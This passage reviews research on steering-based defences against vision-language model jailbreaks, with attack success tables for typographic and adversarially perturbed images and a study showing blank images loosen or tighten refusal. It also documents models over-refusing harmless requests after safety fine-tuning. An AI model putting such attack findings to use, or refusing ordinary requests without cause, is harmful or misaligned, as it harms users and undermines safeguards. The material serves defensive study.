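Wei and colleagues objected to the data behind ShiftDC. Moving the harm from the text to the image also changes the wording, so an attack may succeed because of the new wording and not the image. Some harms, such as fraud or invasion of privacy, are also hard to show in a picture. They therefore studied requests whose typed text stays openly harmful when an image accompanies it.

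With such requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B separated harmful from harmless inputs quite clearly. In a principal component analysis of the last-token activations at layer 19, the first component separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated the harmful requests the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B gave similar results.

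JRS-Rem uses the difference in activations between answered and refused requests. Wei and colleagues took 50 harmful image inputs that the model answered and 50 that it refused, all from HADES, and kept only examples on which a keyword list and two judge models agreed. They subtracted the average activation of the refused group from that of the answered group and divided the result by its length to get a unit vector d. This vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, and they call it the jailbreak direction.

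At inference time, the model reads the typed request once without the image and once with it. JRS-Rem takes the difference between the two last-token activations, Δh, and computes two numbers at each layer:

- a = Δh·d, the distance that the image moves the activation towards answering;
- c = a / ‖Δh‖, the share of the shift that lies along d, which is also the cosine similarity between Δh and d.

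The method subtracts ad from the activation only when c exceeds 0.2. Wei and colleagues found that c was usually above 0.3 for successful attacks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

The arithmetic is almost the same as in ShiftDC. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (−2, −1) for the text without an image and (0, 3) for the full input. Then a = 4.4 and c is about 0.98, so JRS-Rem subtracts (2.64, 3.52) and gets (−2.64, −0.52), as before. If the image had moved the activation to (2, −3.5) instead, c would be only about 0.08 and JRS-Rem would not change the activation, while ShiftDC would still make a small correction.

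The two methods differ in their direction, their threshold, and what they compare the image with. JRS-Rem restores the value for the typed request alone, so it needs no caption. It also makes no correction when an image moves the activation towards refusal, which matters because even a blank image makes some models stricter.

### Results for JRS-Rem

Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem against several other defences. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three methods, a keyword list and two judge models, labelled the reply harmful. The keyword list contains refusal phrases, not words like "illegal", so an answer with a warning attached usually counted as a successful attack. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with images that combine a picture with text. The first four numeric columns are attack success rates (%), and the last two are utility scores, where higher is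 better.

| Defence | HADES, harm in text | MM-SafetyBench, harm in text | HADES, harm only in image | MM-SafetyBench, harm only in image | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 32.1 | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 27.3 | 1292.3 |
| Caption instead of image | 31.6 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 30.1 | 1505.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 679.8 |
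| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 60.4 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 19.1 | 31.6 | 1754.9 |

JRS-Rem did very well when the typed request was harmful. Two experiments support the choice of direction. Removing the component along d left 12.4% of the HADES attacks successful, while removing a random component of equal size left 84.2%. Adding d at the typical strength of a successful attack made the model answer 79.9% of the harmful requests it had refused, while a random vector of the same length made it answer 1.6%.

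The direction also depends little on the dataset used to estimate it. Using MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K instead of HADES changed the success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Wei and colleagues also tested an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. They optimised a patch of the image against the defended model, with a penalty for triggering the correction. At most 14% of 100 attacks succeeded, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without knowledge of the defence. This tested only one kind of attack on one model, but few of the other steering methods have been tested in a similar way.

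JRS-Rem has less room to improve safety in newer models. On HADES, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of the attacks without steering and 0.9% with JRS-Rem. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 86.8% to 85.3% with JRS-Rem, which makes the method harder to justify for this model.

Utility depends heavily on the threshold. With no threshold, LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 64.0% to 59.3%, while with a threshold of 0.2 it did not change. JRS-Rem preserves performance on ordinary questions mainly by not intervening on them. Wei and colleagues tested utility only on MM-Vet, ScienceQA and MME, so it is unknown whether JRS-Rem would also preserve performance on harmless questions that look dangerous.

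When only the image was harmful, LLaVA with JRS-Rem still answered 35.3% of the HADES attacks, about the same as with AdaShield's written instruction. This may be because JRS-Rem returns the activation's coordinate along d to its value for the typed text alone, and a text like a request to demonstrate "this activity" gives the model little reason to refuse. On InternVL-Chat-19B, however, JRS-Rem cut the rate from 67.7% to 3.6%, so it can evidently work even when the text isn't harmful. The steered model may be responding as if there were no image and asking what the user means, which judges would also count as safe.

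### Why ShiftDC did worse in the second study

Wei and colleagues' results for ShiftDC agree with those in the original paper where the tests are most alike. On MM-SafetyBench with the harm only in the image, Zou and colleagues reduced attack success from 70.5% to 43.6%, and Wei and colleagues from 67.2% to 38.3%. ShiftDC looks much weaker in Wei and colleagues' table than in the original paper because of its results on HADES. Both teams computed s from MM-SafetyBench requests, so the direction may partly reflect the wording of that benchmark's requests or the style of its pictures.

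Replacing the image with a caption also worked far better than ShiftDC in the second study. On HADES with harmful text, captions reduced attack success to 31.6%, while ShiftDC reduced it only to 72.9%. ShiftDC gives the activation the same safety coordinate as the caption version, so if that coordinate determined whether the model refuses, both methods should have had similar attack success rates. Either s is a poor safety direction for these requests, or the rest of the activation, which ShiftDC is designed to preserve, also affects refusal.

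CMRM did even worse on utility, with its MME score falling from 1754.9 to 679.8, although Liu and colleagues had reported only small losses on other tests. Wei and colleagues describe CMRM as subtracting the vector, as its faulty published formula does, so the rerun may have moved activations the wrong way. Attack success fell on most tests, however, which is some evidence against that.

### Unrecognised, or recognised and not refused?

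The two teams' results still conflict on what happens inside the model. One team's probes could barely distinguish harmful image inputs from harmless ones, while the other's could do so almost perfectly.

The choice of model cannot explain this, because both teams used LLaVA-1.5-7B. The small size of Zou and colleagues' training set cannot explain it alone, since probes trained on the same number of text inputs reached 90%.

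The datasets explain much more, because Wei and colleagues' harmful inputs state the harm in typed words, which the decoder can recognise without using the image. Their probes show that harm in a typed request is still detectable when an image is added, but not that the model recognises harm in a picture, which Zou and colleagues tested. The harmful and harmless inputs also came from different sources, and Wei and colleagues don't describe making typographic versions of the harmless ones, so a probe could have picked up the style of the images along with the harm.

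When only the image showed the harm, many of the answers in Wei and colleagues' study contained safety warnings. This is their one piece of evidence suggesting that the model had detected such harm, but it is weak evidence about what the model represented before it began to answer. Warnings often come at the end of a reply, as in their example of a model that gives instructions for hacking and then adds that hacking is illegal. By then, the model could have detected the danger from its own instructions. Their list of warning phrases also includes "it is important to note", which is common in harmless answers too.

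The two teams' definitions also conflict. Zou and colleagues count words such as "illegal" and "harmful" as signs of refusal, while Wei and colleagues count them as signs of recognition without refusal, so the same reply could support either theory. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) avoids this by judging recognition and refusal separately. It classes a reply that mentions the specific hazard but still gives the help as "informed compliance", and a reply that declines without showing understanding as a "blind refusal". Wei and colleagues' theory predicts many cases of informed compliance, so counting them would test it better than a list of keywords.

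The success of JRS-Rem does not show which theory is correct either, since steering along a refusal direction can produce refusals under both. The harmfulness and refusal signals may also be impossible to separate in the middle layers, where these methods work best. In two text-only models, *HARC* found the two directions tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in late layers.

Better evidence comes from tests that check separately what a model sees and what it concludes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that models often saw the dangerous detail in an image but still judged the image safe. They also measured how far such images moved the last-token activation towards an "unsafe" verdict. When a model saw the detail but missed the danger, the activation moved only 13% to 24% as far as in pairs that the model judged correctly. When the model did not see the detail, the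 activation moved 1% to 3% as far.

These cases fit neither theory neatly. The model has recognised the object, but its last-token activation barely reflects the danger, so it seems unlikely that the model recognised the request as harmful and then failed to refuse. When the question was about the detail, activations at the text after the image moved 75% to 85% as far as in correctly judged pairs, but only 9% to 20% as far when it was about safety.

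Video models show a similar gap. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) tested six of them on harmful videos, paired with either an openly harmful question or a harmless-sounding one. On average, attacks succeeded 35.84% of the time with the harmful question and 48.33% with the harmless-sounding one. The models labelled the videos' content with 81% to 95% accuracy. In four models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question moved activations towards refusal more than a harmless text question did, but less than a harmful text question did. In the two Qwen models, it did not move them towards refusal at all. When a prompt told the models to look for harmful visual evidence and base their decision on it, the average attack success rate fell to 0.80%, so the information was available to them. The paper does not report how often the models refused harmless videos with this prompt.

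The answer to the dispute therefore depends on whether the harm is in the text or only in the image. When the typed request is harmful, the evidence favours Wei and colleagues, and restoring the model's response to the text is often enough. When only the image is harmful, models often identify what it shows without treating the request as dangerous, which is closer to Zou and colleagues' probe results. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) likewise found that refusal in ten VLMs depended primarily on the typed request.

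When the harm is in the image, a correction needs a reference that includes it, and a caption can provide one. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested this with 57 pairs of requests that share an image and differ in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 43 pairs correctly with the image, 42 with a caption instead, and 23 with neither.

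## What a blank image does to refusal in 22 model settings

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem all start from evidence that images weaken refusal. Most of that evidence comes from harmful requests alone, so it can't show whether an image makes a model worse at recognising harm or just less willing to refuse. To find out, Zhang and colleagues sent models both harmful and harmless requests, with and without a blank image.

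### Requests and models

The requests come from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal. One set has 655 harmful requests, and the other has 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one asking how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. None of them mentions an image. Without an image, models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the harmless set, so adding one could raise or lower the rate.

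Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open VLMs from nine families. Five can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, and testing both modes gave 22 settings. Each model received every request once as text alone and once with a plain white image of 1024 × 768 pixels. The image came after the request in 19 settings and before it in the other three (Pixtral-12B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B).

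The study used only English requests from one benchmark. The models always generated the most probable next token, so ordinary sampling might give different rates. The study did not test hosted systems, which may add their own filters.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A sentry who expects an attack will challenge more intruders, and also more friends, without having any better eyesight. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures eyesight and jumpiness separately. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are then:

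d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. (Zhang and colleagues also add a half to each count and one to each total, which keeps z finite when a model refuses everything or nothing.)

The formulas assume that each request has a level of apparent risk and that the model refuses every request above a cutoff. They also assume that risk levels in the two sets follow bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion, c, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between them. A lower c means more refusals. Zhang and colleagues call c the refusal threshold and reverse the sign of its change, so that a positive shift means a stricter model.

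The table works this out for the "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Zong and colleagues trained after removing harmful examples from the data.

| Input | Harmful refused | z(H) | Harmless refused | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 61.8% | 0.30 | 20.9% | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Blank image | 29.3% | −0.54 | 4.8% | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, but its threshold for refusing rose by 0.85 standard deviations. Refusals of harmful requests fell by half, so someone who tested only those requests might well have concluded that the image made the model worse at recognizing harm.

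Qwen3-VL-2B moved the other way. With the blank image, its refusal rate rose from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. Its c fell from −0.52 to −1.25 and its d′ from 1.53 to 1.19, so it became stricter and somewhat worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The criterion, c, describes behaviour, so it can't show what changed inside the model. If an image made every request look safer by the same amount, c would rise just as it would if the model's threshold for refusing rose. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the image changes the model's judgement of harm.

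*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the same two measures to 13 models under different system prompts. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and c was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. For comparison, a blank image moved c by an average of 0.42 in the 22 VLM settings, though the models and requests were different. A blank image can evidently affect c as much as an explicit instruction does, but its effect is much harder to predict.

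### Ten stricter settings and seven looser ones

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95% confidence interval excluded zero), making 10 stricter and 7 looser. Sixteen of the 17 shifts remained clear after correction for multiple comparisons. The shifts correlated at 0.99 with those from a second judge model. The table shows refusal rates for ten of the settings, first with text alone and then with the blank image.

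| Setting | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Threshold shift | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 → 89.2 | 5.8 → 23.0 | +0.76 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 → 92.5 | 4.5 → 15.6 | +0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 | +0.52 | −0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | 87.2 → 95.4 | 56.8 → 71.9 | +0.48 | +0.14 |
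| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 → 23.8 | 3.6 → 4.2 | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5 → 93.4 | 50.8 → 27.8 | −0.54 | +0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7 → 71.0 | 22.9 → 3.0 | −0.95 | +0.36 |

In 14 settings, the blank image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, and the two rates moved in the same direction in all 14. This check compares each request with and without the image and doesn't depend on the bell curves.

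A shifting threshold explains only part of the change in refusals. The image also clearly lowered d′ in 8 settings and raised it in 3. The most striking case is Pixtral-12B, which refused half as many harmful requests with the image, while its refusals of harmless requests barely changed, so the image mainly made it worse at distinguishing the two.

In the seven looser settings, a blank image lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 4.1 to 32.5 percentage points. The answers were not graded for harmful content, so these figures are an upper limit on what an attacker gains. But the attack takes no effort, and a filter for harmful pictures would not catch it. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing any image-based attack with a blank image before attributing its success to what the picture shows. By that standard, some of the attack success rates in earlier studies are probably weaker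 evidence about the effect of harmful pictures than they seem.

Zhang and colleagues could not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Reasoning affects some models, but not consistently. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B became looser and the Instruct version stricter, while both versions of Kimi-VL became stricter. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with it on.

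The two LLaVA versions, "Clean" and "Mixed", are a better clue. They have the same architecture, but Zong and colleagues added VLGuard, their set of about 3,000 safety examples with images, to the Mixed version's training data. With a blank image, the Mixed version became stricter and the Clean version became looser.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in two newer models after training on VLGuard. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of a set of harmless instructions given as text alone, 32.6% with a related image and 42.2% with a white one. InternVL2.5-8B refused 38.0%, 42.5% and 48.7%, respectively. About two-thirds of VLGuard's examples are unsafe, and the answers it provides for these are mostly plain refusals that begin "I'm sorry". A model trained on such data can apparently learn to refuse because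 an image is present.

The instructions came from MSSBench, which pairs each instruction with one image that makes it safe and another that makes it dangerous. Before the training, Qwen2-VL-7B responded appropriately in 99.2% of the safe situations and 5.0% of the dangerous ones. Afterwards, the figures were 64.4% and 62.1%. If a failure in a safe situation counts as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.8 before the training and 0.7 after. Nearly all of the extra caution therefore came from a lower threshold, and the model became no better at telling which images were dangerous.

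### Photographs, image size and filler text

Models might react to a blank white image because it is an unusual thing to attach to a request, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one everyday photograph, and again with twenty photographs in rotation. Across the 22 settings, the threshold shifts from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with those from the single photograph and at 0.93 with those from the twenty. The average size of the shift was also nearly identical. A few settings differed. For example, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct shifted by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the twenty photographs.

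Image size also made little difference. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller images, larger images, and several images at once in 17 of the settings. In the 15 that had shown a clear shift with the standard blank image, the shift never changed direction. The smaller image produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift in 11 of the 12 settings that allowed one.

These results agree with Yin and colleagues' account of activations in five VLMs. They argue that the direction of the shift reflects the presence of an image, while its length reflects how strongly the image affects the model. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images moved activations further than harmless images did.

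An image also makes the input longer, and length alone might change refusal. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same token length. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, the filler did not reproduce the shift. Its effect was much smaller in 9 of those settings, and it moved the threshold the opposite way in the other 2. For GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on, the threshold shifted by −0.56 with the image and +0.41 with the filler.

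The control failed in the remaining 4 settings, where the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image or further. Gemma-3-12B shifted by +0.65 with an image and +0.85 with filler. For Gemma, InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the effect could therefore come from length rather than vision.

### Where the image acts

Zhang and colleagues ran four more tests to find where in the model the image changes the outcome. Three of the tests required access to activations, and they ran those on at most five models.

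In 19 settings the image comes after the request, so it cannot affect the activations at the request's own tokens. The blank image still clearly shifted the threshold in 14 of them. In these 14 settings, the image must affect refusal at a later point, without changing any harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found it in text-only models.

Another test kept the image tokens in the input but blocked all later positions from attending to them. Attention is the mechanism by which later positions draw on information from earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

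| Model and requests | Text alone | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved refusal back towards the text-only rate in all five models, though with only 100 requests the result for Kimi-VL was not statistically clear. Part of the shift remained in both LLaVA versions, and the Clean version recovered less than a third of its lost refusals on harmless requests. In LLaVA the image comes before the request, so blocking may also change how the model processes the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking only the last nine of the 36 layers had no clear effect, so the model must have picked up the relevant image information in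 earlier layers.

Zhang and colleagues computed Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction in each model and measured how far activations at the last input token lay along it. They fitted the relation between this signal and refusal on text-only requests, then used it to predict how the image would change refusals of harmless requests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they predicted a rise of 15.4 points, and the actual rise was 27.6. For LLaVA Clean, they predicted a fall of 13.3 points, and the actual fall was 16.6. For MiMo-VL, the predicted fall was about twice the actual one.

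In the other two models, Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, refusals rose by 19.0 and 15.2 points, but the signal predicted almost no change. Yet in Kimi-VL, the signal distinguished refused from answered text requests very well. A direction that tracks refusal closely on text can therefore miss a large change caused by an image. This is a risk for any method that monitors or steers VLMs with directions learned from text.

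In the last test, Zhang and colleagues changed the activations directly. They took the average change that the blank image makes at the last input token in layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B, then added it to text-only requests and subtracted it from requests with an image, using 100 harmless requests and a random direction of the same length as a control.

| Input and change | Refused, out of 100 | Difference |
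|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 44 | – |
| Text alone, image's shift added | 65 | +21 |
| Text alone, random direction added | 39 | −5 |
| Blank image | 81 | – |
| Blank image, image's shift removed | 64 | −17 |
| Blank image, random direction removed | 79 | −2 |

Neither random direction had a clear effect. With no image in the input, a change at one token position and one layer reproduced about half of the image's effect. This is the strongest of the four tests because it shows causation, not just correlation, but it covers only one model and harmless requests. The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests with or without the image, which left little room for an increase.

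### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li and colleagues tested ten VLMs with blank and other images and concluded that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect. In their data, adding a blank image to the same text changed refusal rates by up to 34 percentage points.

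The two studies' measurements agree closely where they overlap. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 97.0% to 98.5% in Li and colleagues' study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. The studies disagree because they used different requests. Li and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least eight of their ten models refused it as text, so most models could not become much stricter on these requests. Their harmless requests were ordinary instructions, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 2.0% of them as text and 5.3% with a blank image. On the risky-sounding requests from OR-Bench, the same model's refusal rate rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. Images can change a model's decisions most on borderline requests, and Li and colleagues' set contained few of them.

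However, their results include an exception to their conclusion. A blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to 95.6% on harmful requests and from 6.1% to 15.3% on harmless ones. Calculating c from these rates gives a shift of about +0.58, not far from the +0.73 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model.

Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to requests that models reliably refuse as text, and it is reasonable for those requests. The text still matters in the newer study, where every model refused a larger share of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones, with or without the image. But the conclusion fails as a general claim about refusal. A developer who relied on it would expect refusal rates from text-only tests to stay the same once users attach pictures, and in most of these settings they changed.

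### Which way do images push activations?

LLaVA Clean became much less strict with a blank image, and its refusal signal fell. This fits both Zou and colleagues' finding that images move activations towards the "safe" side and Liu and colleagues' argument that images move activations out of the region where safety training works.

A blank image made other models more likely to refuse. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the refusal signal also rose, and adding the image's activation shift to text-only prompts produced refusals. D'Incà and colleagues similarly found that image activations can align with the refusal direction whatever the picture shows. The finding that images push activations towards "safe" therefore applies only to particular models, and the two that Zou and colleagues probed are both old. A model could in principle represent a request as less harmful and still become more likely to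 refuse it, so refusal rates alone don't show how the harmfulness signal changes in the stricter models.

Whether an image raises or lowers refusal matters a great deal for steering. CMRM removes the image's shift to restore refusals, but removing it in Qwen3-VL-8B made the model refuse less. That was an improvement on these harmless requests, because the image had caused the extra refusals. Before choosing a correction, a developer would need to test the model on both harmful and harmless requests to learn how images affect its refusals.

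## Steering away from directions found in adversarial images: ASTRA

CMRM and JRS-Rem compare a request that includes an image to the same request without one, so part of the difference they measure comes from the presence of an image. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) compares an adversarial image with the same image after masking a few of its tokens. Both inputs contain an image, so the effect of having one should largely cancel out.

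Wang and colleagues' defence, ASTRA, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, turns this comparison into a direction and moves activations away from it while the model writes its answer. They also tested steering vectors derived from text and concluded that these were ineffective in VLMs, but their results support this conclusion much less strongly than they support ASTRA.

### Finding the image tokens that lead to compliance

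Wang and colleagues began with 16 photographs whose pixels they had altered to make a model comply with harmful requests. For each photograph, they did the following:

1. They masked a random selection of the image's tokens and measured the log-probability that the model would begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". They repeated this for 96 random selections.
2. They fitted a linear model that predicts this log-probability from which tokens are present. They used Lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of unimportant tokens to zero.
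3. They masked the 15 tokens with the largest weights. They then gave the VLM the full image and the masked image, each with an empty user request, and subtracted the last-token activation for the masked image from the one for the full image.

If masking a certain token lowers the log-probability by 2, regardless of which other tokens are masked, that token gets a weight of about 2. Many VLMs use hundreds of tokens per image, so 96 measurements are enough only if a few tokens account for most of the effect on the log-probability. Wang and colleagues repeated the estimate three times per image with different harmful requests, which should reduce the noise.

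The steering vector v is the average difference over the n images:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(full image) − h(masked image)]

Wang and colleagues used an empty request so that v would not depend on a particular request's wording. They describe v as the direction of harmful responses, but it is probably closer to a refusal direction with its sign reversed than to a harmfulness direction, because they picked the tokens for making "Sure" more likely.

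### From a fixed strength to a centred projection

ASTRA changes the activations of the tokens that the model generates, at a single layer (14 in the 7B model and 20 in the 13B models). It leaves the activations of the input alone. Let u = v/‖v‖ be the unit vector along v. The simplest rule subtracts a fixed amount:

h′ = h − αu

This changes every answer equally, including answers to harmless requests. A one-sided rule makes the change depend on the cosine similarity between the activation and u:

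h′ = h − α max(cos(h, u), 0) u

An activation that points away from u has a negative cosine with u, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the correction grows as the activation's direction gets closer to u.

The one-sided rule works only if harmful and harmless activations have clearly different angles to u, and often they may not. Suppose u = (0, 1) and activations cluster around h₀ = (20, 10). A harmless answer has the activation (21, 9), and a harmful one has (21, 11). Their cosine similarities to u are 9/22.8 = 0.39 and 11/23.7 = 0.46, so the rule corrects the harmless answer about 85% as much as the harmful one. The cluster's position mostly determines both angles, and the difference between the two answers changes them very little. If the cluster were around (20, −10) instead, both cosines would be negative and the rule would correct neither answer.

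Subtracting h₀ first leaves (1, −1) for the harmless answer and (1, 1) for the harmful one. Their cosine similarities to u are now −0.71 and 0.71, so the rule can leave the harmless answer alone. ASTRA's final formula includes this centering:

h′ = h − α max(cos(h − h₀, u) · ‖h‖, 0) u

With α = 0.1, the correction to the harmful activation is 0.1 × 0.71 × 23.7, or about 1.7, which moves it to (21, 9.3). To estimate h₀, Wang and colleagues showed the model 21 photographs, asked "What is the image about?" for each, and averaged the activations of the tokens it generated.

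ASTRA's formula can push a harmful activation past the centre to the other side, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as removing harmful directions. In the example, the harmful activation lay 1 unit above the centre along u, and the correction moved it down by 1.7 units. The size of the correction depends on the length of the whole activation, not on its distance from the centre. The supplement to the published version, *Steering Away from Harm* (2025), lists values of α between 5 and 15. If activations lie further from the origin than from h₀, as in the example, these values move a harmful activation at least five times as far as removing its component along u would require, which takes it well past the centre.

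### Results on adversarial images

Wang and colleagues paired 110 harmful requests with 30 new adversarial images and used a classifier to check whether the replies were harmful. They limited how far each colour value in an image could change. A limit of 16/255, for example, allows a change of up to 16 steps on a 0 to 255 scale. The table shows attack success rates (%) for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Steering | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
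|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.27 | 70.46 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| Random vector, centred | 64.55 | 67.27 | 69.09 | 76.36 |
| Text-derived refusal vector | 29.09 | 31.82 | 21.82 | 52.73 |
| Whole-image vector, centred | 46.82 | 47.28 | 42.73 | 22.73 |
| ASTRA without centering | 50.00 | 24.55 | 51.82 | 72.73 |
| ASTRA | 6.06 | 5.00 | 18.18 | 15.45 |

At the smallest limit, ASTRA reduced the number of successful attacks from 74 out of 110 to about 7. The random vector had almost no effect, so the direction matters. The choice of tokens also matters, because 46.82% of attacks still succeeded with the whole-image vector, which is the average difference between an adversarial image and an empty one.

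Without centering, ASTRA left 50.00% of attacks successful at the smallest limit. Centering may not explain all of this gap, because the published one-sided formula also lacks the factor ‖h‖. If Wang and colleagues used that formula unchanged and with the same α, the steering may have been weaker.

Unsteered Qwen2-VL answered none of the 110 requests when they were paired with ordinary photographs, so the adversarial changes account for all of the attacks' success on that model. Unsteered MiniGPT-4 answered 24.55% of the requests with ordinary photographs, but only 9.09% with adversarial images and ASTRA, so ASTRA must do more in that model than cancel the effect of the altered pixels.

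### Are text-derived vectors ineffective?

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of text-derived vector, one for refusal and one for jailbreak prompts written in text, using methods other researchers had developed for text-only models. Besides the harmful requests, they gave the models 100 sentence openings likely to lead to offensive text, and a classifier scored how toxic the continuations were. The table gives results at the smallest perturbation limit, and lower numbers are better throughout.

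| Model and measure | No steering | Refusal vector | Jailbreak vector | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, attack success (%) | 67.27 | 29.09 | 68.18 | 6.06 |
| MiniGPT-4, attack success (%) | 44.55 | 20.00 | 33.64 | 9.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5, attack success (%) | 51.82 | 23.64 | 23.64 | 4.55 |
| Qwen2-VL, toxicity (%) | 50.50 | 46.14 | 66.74 | 15.52 |
| MiniGPT-4, toxicity (%) | 39.73 | 25.76 | 19.73 | 11.30 |
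| LLaVA-1.5, toxicity (%) | 83.70 | 66.72 | 52.61 | 36.02 |

The refusal vector more than halved the attack success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and perturbation limit, so "ineffective" is not a fair description of it, though it is fair for the jailbreak vector on Qwen2-VL. On MiniGPT-4 at a limit of 64/255, 17.27% of attacks succeeded with the refusal vector, compared with 15.46% with ASTRA.

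The toxicity scores support Wang and colleagues better, especially on Qwen2-VL, where the refusal vector barely reduced toxicity. However, a model can continue an offensive opening politely without refusing, so a refusal vector may be poorly suited to this test.

ASTRA had several advantages over the text-derived vectors besides getting its direction from images. Wang and colleagues built its vector from the same kind of attack they used in the test, with the same perturbation limit and photographs from the same classes, and tuned its strength on another 25 adversarial images. ASTRA also used the centred rule, while the text-derived vectors came from methods that steer with a fixed strength. The published ablations do not combine a text-derived vector with the centred rule, so we can't tell from them whether the problem with the text-derived vectors was their source or how they were applied.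 D'Incà and colleagues later had considerable success with refusal directions learned from text.

Wang and colleagues also object that a refusal vector makes a model refuse all requests more often, including harmless ones. This is plausible when the steering strength is fixed, but they report no refusal rates on harmless requests and no utility scores for either text-derived vector. They compared fixed and adaptive strength only with ASTRA's vector, on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. Fixed-strength steering defended well but lowered MM-Vet scores, while adaptive steering largely preserved them. *PatchBench* (2026) similarly gives fixed-strength refusal steering as an example of a method that has high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably degrades answers to harmless ones. Both results are evidence against steering every input equally, but not against learning the direction from text.

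*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for ASTRA and both text-derived vectors that match these results to the second decimal. It therefore appears to reuse the numbers rather than provide independent support for the comparison.

### Transfer to other attacks

A direction learned from altered pixels might not help when the harm is in what an image shows or in text written on it. Wang and colleagues tested this with 80 requests from MM-SafetyBench for each type of image, using the vector from adversarial images with the smallest perturbation limit. The table shows attack success rates (%) without and with ASTRA.

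| Model | Generated picture | Picture with text | Typographic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.75 → 3.75 | 43.25 → 8.75 | 43.75 → 11.25 |
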